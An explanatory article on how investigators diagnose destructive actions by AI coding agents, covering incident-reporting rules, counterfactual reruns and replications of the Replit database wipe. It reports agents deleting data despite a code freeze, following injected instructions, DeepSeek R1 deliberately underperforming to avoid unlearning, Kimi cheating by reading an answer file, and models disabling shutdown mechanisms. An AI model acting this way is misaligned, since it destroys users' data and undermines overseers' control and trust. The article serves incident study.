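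It is unclear when this reporting duty takes effect in practice. In September 2025, the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date. The amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date but postpones the sections that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. Incident reporting is in a different chapter, so legally the duty seems to apply already, but it covers high-risk systems, whose definition mostly doesn't apply until December 2027. The amendment also changed who receives some reports. Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider that built a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model generally reports to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models.

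Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, have had a separate duty to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the relevant article. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The template follows a voluntary code of practice. Under a 2025 draft of that code, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, developers would report the chain of events and a root cause analysis that describes the relevant model outputs as far as possible. These details are closer to what investigators need for a diagnosis than the deadlines in Article 73 are.

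Few deletions by coding agents would trigger any of these duties. An assistant that tidies a bookkeeper's files isn't normally a high-risk system. The model's developer might have to report a very large loss as serious harm to property, though it isn't clear that a company's deleted records would qualify. California's law on frontier models requires reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only for events such as injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. New York adopted the same definition of a reportable event. A firm that loses 1,200 invoices has to rely on its own logs and whatever the vendor agrees to share.

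A mandatory report may not establish the cause either. Sidhu and colleagues note that providers initially use the Commission's form to report what went wrong and the likely cause, and give the definitive root cause in a final report. A provider could therefore write "the agent misunderstood the request" in the initial report before anyone had looked at the model's input.

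## Rerunning the incident with the suspected cause removed

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm has perfect logs showing that the agent read the supplier's planted instruction and deleted the `exports` folder a minute later. That order of events fits an injected instruction, but the agent might have deleted the folder anyway. The logs can't rule this out because they cover only the session that took place. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, raise the same objection to studies that sort agents' failures by reading finished transcripts, since a reader can't distinguish what caused a failure from what merely happened alongside it.

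Language models have done poorly at identifying which step in a log caused a failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports a best accuracy of about 14% on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark for this task.

An investigator can learn more by running the session many times, both with and without the suspected cause, as in the test for planted text. The change to make depends on the diagnosis being tested.

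| Suspected cause | Change to the bookkeeper's case | Result that supports the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Broad reading | Ask the agent to "delete the files in `exports/replaced`" | It leaves the other invoices alone |
| False state belief | Correct the March note to say that the archive is empty | It keeps the folder |
| Tool error | Run the logged command without the model, with `OLD` set correctly | Only the subfolder disappears |
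| Disregarded prohibition | Remove the rule from the input | It deletes the folder about as often as before |
| Injected instruction | Replace the planted text with neutral text of the same length | It keeps the folder |

The test works differently when an agent ignored a rule against deleting files, because such a rule doesn't cause a deletion. Rerunning the incident without the rule shows whether it had any influence. If deletions become much more common, the rule usually worked and the original session was an exception.

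### Estimating the effect of a hazard

Wang and colleagues apply this method to published incidents. They treat each incident report as a claim that some hazard in the environment led to the harm. They then build one copy of the environment with the hazard and a matched control without it, and run the same model in both. The hazard's effect for that model is

τ = Pr[harm | hazard present] − Pr[harm | hazard removed]

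The researchers set the hazard themselves, so nothing else should differ between the two groups of sessions. If a model causes harm in 40% of sessions with the hazard and 0% without it, τ is 0.4. The claim holds for that model if τ is greater than zero.

The estimate depends on five conditions:

- With the hazard present, some course of action leads to the harm.
- With the hazard removed, no course of action does.
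- The two copies differ only in the hazard.
- An agent doing the task in the normal way comes across the hazard.
- Every element comes from the incident report or a primary source, and neutral defaults fill the gaps.

The first three make the difference in harm rates a fair estimate of the hazard's effect in the rebuilt incident. The last two determine how closely that incident resembles the original. The researchers run a deliberately reckless script and a careful one through both copies, and compare the files, tools and prompts. They use a model from a different vendor than the builder's to check that ordinary work leads to the hazard. A build fails if it adds a rule, hint or source of pressure that isn't in the incident report.

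Under the second condition, the control's harm rate should be zero whatever the agent does, so in practice τ is essentially the harm rate with the hazard present. The control sessions are mainly useful for detecting faulty builds, such as a task that causes harm by itself. Some harm occurred in the control sessions of six of the 108 replications, most of it in two that involved shopping.

### The Replit replication

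In the rebuilt Replit incident, a user reports that the executive search in a demo application is broken. The system prompt declares a code freeze. The test setup recreates the table of executives in the live site's database, so an agent that runs `make test` to check its repair wipes 1,206 records. In the control, the tests create their tables in a temporary database.

Wang and colleagues report that the models wiped the live records in about half the incident sessions and in none of 15 control sessions. Suppose, for illustration, that the counts were 7 of 15 and 0 of 15. If the hazard made no difference, the seven harmful sessions would be scattered at random among the thirty. The chance that all seven would fall in the incident group is C(15,7) / C(30,7), or 6,435 / 2,035,800, about 0.003. This is a one-sided Fisher's exact test.

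Small samples are much less informative. In a second illustration, a model causes harm in 3 of 3 incident sessions and 0 of 3 control sessions. This is the largest difference possible with three sessions of each kind, but it would still occur by chance 1 time in 20, a probability of 0.05. Wang and colleagues call a replication "supported" only if this probability is below 0.05 after a correction for testing many replications, so this result would not qualify.

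They pool five models to get larger samples, but this can hide large differences between the models. GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the Replit records in the main runs or in 60 further sessions, which puts its true rate below about 6%. GPT-5.6-sol wiped them in none of three sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of three. If each model ran about equally often, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash must have wiped them in nearly every session for the overall rate to be about half.

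The team also ran the replication in two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both agents asked for permission because of the freeze, and neither lost any records in three sessions. Three sessions are too few to show that Claude Code made Sonnet more careful, but the permission requests are further evidence that the task didn't force a violation.

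The experiment supports the claim that the shared database made an ordinary step harmful. It doesn't show whether the original agent disregarded the freeze, because both copies include the freeze and an agent can run the tests in both. Testing that diagnosis would require a copy without the freeze. The rebuilt incident may also unfold differently from the original. Lemkin's agent reportedly issued destructive commands after seeing empty query results, and the public accounts don't mention it running tests.

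### Results across the replications

Each of the five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions and in at most 1% of control sessions. Every replication copies a situation in which an agent had already gone wrong, so these aren't failure rates for everyday work.

Of the 108 replications, 32 passed the test in the main runs, 23 produced some harm but not enough to pass, 51 produced none, and two had no control. Wang and colleagues also report reproducing the harm in 89% of replications, but that figure counts any replication in which at least one session ended in harm, including later sessions with other models or revised builds. Older or weaker models reproduced the harm in 23 of the 51 without any change to the build. Another 16 produced harm in later rounds, for example after the researchers allowed more turns or added a missing detail about the product. The 89% figure shows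 that most of the reported harms can happen, but 32 is the better count of claims with statistical support.

In repeated runs, GPT-5.6-luna deleted files through links in 30 of 30 sessions, ran a cleanup script that reached the home directory in 30 of 30, and deleted iCloud placeholders in 28 of 30. But it never deleted emails in 30 sessions of the rebuilt OpenClaw incident. In the replications that the researchers attribute to a disregarded instruction, neither GPT model caused harm, while the other three models did in 23% to 30% of sessions. Each of the five models caused harm in 17% to 21% of sessions that involved a wrong target. For some current models, an unnoticed fact about the system is therefore a more likely cause of data loss than a disregarded instruction.

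The commercial products had a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues ran each product three times on ten replications of destructive actions. Both products deleted the iCloud placeholders every time but caused no harm in the other nine replications, including one that involved running `terraform destroy` with an old state file.

### Warnings, neutral notes and repeated rules

Removing a hazard shows that it mattered, but not why the agent failed to avoid it. Wang and colleagues therefore kept the hazard in place and changed one other thing at a time. They tested each model on the 7 to 11 replications in which it had caused harm in at least two of its three main sessions.

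| Change | Sessions that ended in harm |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| Neutral note after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
| Note stating the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| Note stating the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at most 62% for the others |
| Rule repeated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| Safe method available but not mentioned | 67% to 100% |
| Safe method named in the task | 17% to 60% |

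The neutral note, which was as long as the full warning, tested whether the warning worked because of its content or because any interruption makes a model reconsider. Harm barely changed with the neutral note, so the warning's content must have mattered.

Stating the hazard alone did not prevent most of the harm, which suggests that many agents also needed help seeing what it meant for their next step. Repeating the rule also had a fairly small effect, so inattention to the rule explains only some of these failures. Removing the pressure from the task reduced harm to 16% for GPT-5.6-sol, which suggests that urgency contributed too.

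### Sampling the harmful step again

An agent can take a different route each time a whole session is rerun. To find out what led to one particular act, Wang and colleagues cut each of 208 harmful sessions just before the first harmful step. They then had the same model choose its next step five times from the unchanged context and five times under each of several edits to that context.

An edit counted as removing a cause if the model took the harmful step in at least three of the five unchanged repeats, the edit at least halved that rate, with 95% confidence intervals that didn't overlap, and a neutral note in the same place didn't have the same effect.

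With five unchanged repeats and five edited ones, the intervals separate only if the harmful step occurs in every unchanged repeat and in none of the edited ones. An edit with no effect would produce this result by chance less than once in 1,000 tries. But the test misses some useful edits, such as one that reduces the harmful step from five repeats to one. The counts below are therefore better evidence that a cause was present than that it was absent.

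| Result | When a session counts | Sessions | Nearest diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task asked for the step | Removing the request for the step, or the pressure to take it, halves harm | 63 | Broad reading, but a poor fit |
| Never saw the hazard | A warning in the first tool output halves harm, and so does one in the last | 53 | False state belief |
| Early warning not enough | Only a warning in the last output halves harm | 6 | False state belief |
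| Late warning not enough | Only a warning in the first output halves harm | 19 | False state belief, uncertain |
| Rule needed from the user | Repeating the rule in the user's message halves harm | 32 | Disregarded prohibition |
| Followed an attacker's text | Removing the text halves harm | 13 | Injected instruction |
| Followed a third party's text | Removing the text halves harm, and there is no attacker | 21 | Usually a false state belief |
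| Saw the hazard, acted anyway | The model takes the harmful step in four or five of the unchanged repeats, and none of the edits helps enough | 42 | None |
| Rare slip | The model takes the harmful step in two or fewer of the unchanged repeats, and three extra repeats are all harmless | 14 | None |
| At least one cause | Any of the first seven rows applies | 118 | – |
| Several causes | Two or more edits each halve harm | 62 | – |

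A session can appear in several rows. Another 34 sessions fit none of them.

"Task asked for the step" is the poorest match. An agent that runs the tests when a user asks it to has read the request correctly, and the step is harmful because the database is shared. In some of the 63 sessions, the agent may have interpreted a vaguer request too broadly, but the edit doesn't distinguish those sessions from the others. Replacing a vague verb with a precise one and leaving the rest of the task unchanged would be more informative.

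"Never saw the hazard" is a better match for a false state belief, but the name is too specific. The researchers infer that the agent never saw the hazard from the effect of the warning. A warning could equally help an agent that had read the evidence and overlooked it, so the row probably combines cases where the agent lacked information with cases where it overlooked information it had.

Surprisingly, a warning worked in 19 sessions when it came early but not when it came just before the act. The strict threshold may explain some of these sessions. If the harmful step occurred in none of five repeats with the early warning and in one of five with the late one, the session would fall in this row.

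A disregarded prohibition is a fairly good explanation for the 32 sessions in which repeating the rule helped. The edit can't show whether the agent overlooked the original rule or thought it didn't apply, because having the user repeat it could correct either mistake.

None of the five diagnoses fits an agent that sees a clear warning and goes ahead. A disregarded prohibition is the closest, but it applies only when a rule forbade the step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounts for 22 of the 42 sessions and Gemini 3.5 Flash for 15, while GPT-5.6-luna has none. The count may be too high because, with five samples, a session with four harmful repeats can't pass the test even if a warning reduces them to zero. Such a session could end up in this row although the warning worked.

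The table has no row for tool errors because every edit changes the model's input, and a tool error happens after the model has chosen its command. Suppose a warning about links stops an agent from running a deletion that would follow them. The session can then count as "never saw the hazard", even if the agent meant to delete only the folder. An investigator still has to rerun the command itself to see how the shell or harness behaved.

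### Finding the step that decided the outcome

The first harmful step may be too late a point to test, because the agent may already have decided to take it. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent reads an injected instruction, decides to issue a refund, and does the damage one step later by issuing it.

Deletions can work the same way. If an agent has already written "I'll remove the whole folder", it will probably issue the same command every time the investigator samples the next step. A warning added at that point may have no effect, even though it would have changed the plan a minute earlier. This could explain some of the 42 sessions in which the agent seemed to ignore the hazard.

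For each step in the session, Shah's method keeps the earlier steps as they were, lets the model choose that step again and continues each new session to the end. Sampling an early step again also changes everything that follows, so reading a harmless file can look like a cause merely because the agent gets another chance to make the real decision later. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which a new choice still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain, and considers the agent committed after that step.

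The rule worked when Shah tested it on a small artificial system with one known cause, but Shah did not test it on real deletions. The rule also does not cover tools that change the outside world, so an investigator would have to simulate them.

*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser standard. A model proposes several replacements for a step, and the step counts as responsible if at least one of them turns the failure into a success. This is useful for finding places to intervene, but it's too loose for diagnosis, because replacing almost any step before a deletion with "ask the user first" could save the data.

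Reruns are also harder to interpret when causes combine. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent deletes the folder only if it reads the outdated note and also fails to check the archive. Correcting either mistake saves the folder, so each seems fully responsible. Shah divides the responsibility using Shapley values, which average how much each step adds across all combinations of the others. In a test with two equally necessary mistakes, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45. In practice, it may be enough to report that either correction would have worked, as Wang and colleagues do for their 62 sessions with several causes.

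### Edits that change more or less than intended

Investigators can also edit prompts to explain behaviour other than deletion. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system built at Anthropic for this purpose. In CHIVE, one model reads another's responses, picks out something unexpected and runs 5 to 15 experiments to explain it. Each experiment edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs in new responses.

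In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model explained a short program that called `randomNum(10, 2)`. The call returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the function's parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Gemma had evidently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. An agent that relies on a folder name such as `temp` or `old` could make a similar mistake, and rerunning the incident with the folder renamed would test for it.

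The researchers trust the measured change more than CHIVE's written explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They also exclude experiments that change several things at once, and behaviour that shifts with any small rewording.

They used these measurements to test three tools that read a model's internal activity. None of the tools improved another model's predictions of which edits would matter, compared with its predictions from the transcript alone. Most of the behaviours were simple, so the tools may do better on more complicated ones. For now, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive.

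Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz, advised by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, call this kind of investigation model forensics. Singh and Kroiz first read a model's reasoning to find possible explanations, then test these by editing the prompt or environment. In one case, DeepSeek R1 took a maths test and found a document stating that it would be "unlearned" instead of deployed if it scored above 50%. R1 often answered badly on purpose, which looks like self-preservation. But in its reasoning, R1 often seemed unsure whether the user wanted it to do badly, which suggests that it misread what the user wanted.

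Singh and Kroiz tested this by making the user's wishes clearer in two ways, and the deliberate failures largely disappeared, falling to 6% of sessions. When they instead added only a sentence saying that the test was meant to measure R1's maximum ability, R1 still failed on purpose in 50 of 143 sessions (35%). It had read the sentence but given more weight to the document. If they had tried only that sentence, they might have wrongly rejected the explanation. Adding a line such as "only delete old branches" could fail in the same way if the agent still decides for itself which branches are old.

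An edit can also introduce a new cause. Another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, often cheated in a number-guessing test by reading the file containing the answer. Presenting the test as a casual game reduced cheating from 77% to 57%, but it also made the model more likely to look for a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. The 20-point drop may therefore understate how much the original framing mattered. Telling a coding agent that a database is "just a demo" could cause a similar problem, because it removes pressure but also makes data loss seem less serious.

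Removing one cause may have little effect while a stronger one remains. Singh and Kroiz asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a funding email for a company whose product a government used for surveillance, and the model often warned the investors. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden reduced the rate of warnings only from 65% to 59%. After the researchers removed several other reasons for concern, the same change reduced the rate from 19% to 3%. A deletion could likewise have two causes that are each sufficient. Removing either one would then change little, so an investigator who tested them separately might dismiss both.

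These problems are a good reason to look for different kinds of evidence. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on this forensic work, relies on agreement between independent experiments because nobody has a direct record of why a model acted. Agreement is weaker evidence when the experiments share a flaw, such as the same wrong guess about what the agent had seen.

### The dispute over shutdown resistance

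A disagreement about whether models resist shutdown shows how hard a successful edit can be to interpret. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) describes tests in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave thirteen models a simple task that a shutdown would interrupt. Over more than 100,000 trials, some models disabled the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish. One did so in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

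A second team suspected that the models were unsure whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown mattered more. In its test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it learned that asking for the next one would shut down its computer. It complied at once in 84% of 1,000 sessions when told to allow the shutdown, and it complied in all 1,000 when told that allowing it took priority over everything else. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their sessions.

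Clearer wording didn't remove the behaviour in all of Palisade's tests. Schlatter and colleagues found that the result depended on how strong and clear the instruction was and on its placement. Models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt than in the user's message. The second team found Palisade's clearer wording less effective than its own, so the difference in wording explains at least part of the disagreement.

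The perfect compliance fits the idea that the models had misunderstood their priorities. It also fits the possibility that they understood the user wanted them to allow the shutdown but valued finishing the task slightly more, since a stronger instruction could outweigh that preference. The edit shows that the models will obey a sufficiently clear order, which is evidence against a strong drive to keep running, but it doesn't establish whether they had misunderstood the weaker instruction.

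The second team also removed the conflict by telling the models to shut down only after they had submitted their answers, and all of them complied. This is better evidence against a general wish to keep running, because no new instruction was restraining the models. The test still can't distinguish confusion about priorities from a willingness to break a rule to finish the task, since neither would stop a model from shutting down once the task was done.

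The same ambiguity arises when an agent deletes data. Suppose a user reruns the old-branches request with the words "keep everything on the server" added, and the agent now deletes only local branches. The user has found a way to prevent the loss but still doesn't know why it happened. The added words would prevent it whether the original agent thought the request covered the server, never considered the difference between local and server branches, or suspected that the user meant only local branches and went ahead anyway.

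A better edit would produce different results under the rival diagnoses. In the bookkeeper's case, correcting the March note should stop the deletions if the agent deleted the folder because it believed there were copies, but should make little difference if the agent thought "old exports" meant everything from 2025 and never considered the archive. If the deletions continue at the same rate, the false belief is a poor explanation.

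### What a rebuilt incident can leave out

Most of the replications by Wang and colleagues use a different model from the original incident, because public accounts seldom name the exact version. If a current model repeats the mistake, the incident could happen today, but the original model may have made it for a different reason. If no current model repeats it, newer models may have improved. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, reproduced a $441,000 cryptocurrency transfer that none of the five main models had made.

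The simulated setting also differs from real use. All the main runs used one simple harness and ended after at most 26 turns, whereas Lemkin had worked with Replit's agent for days. The builders' choices also affect the results. When another model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first reconstructions, the overall harm rates were very similar, but only 6 of the 11 incidents had the same result, recurring or not, in both versions. So a single reconstruction is weak evidence about a single incident, even if the method works well on average.

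Twelve replications did not reproduce the harm with any model. Seven of them involve destructive actions or cloud operations, including versions of the Kiro deletion and a Terraform deletion, and the builders had to guess most of what led up to the harmful command. In the other five, no model took the reported step. Three come from model evaluations in which nothing in the task gave the agent a reason to take it. The other two are prompt injections that Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised as attacks and refused. Wang and colleagues don't treat these failures as proof that the published accounts are false. A tool output missing from the replication could have given the original agent a reason to act.

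A company with the full session can avoid most of this guesswork by restoring the state just before the deletion, but the restored copy may not behave like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then continued each one with a fixed script instead of a model. Copies restored from the same snapshot always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. They differed because the snapshots hadn't saved the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers restored that position too, every copy matched the original.

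The script's final score was the same in every run, so the fault might not have affected an investigation's conclusion. Still, because such faults can occur, an investigator should first rerun the saved session without edits and compare it with the log, rather than only comparing restored copies with each other. If the unedited copy almost never deletes the data, an edited copy that also keeps it provides no evidence about the cause.
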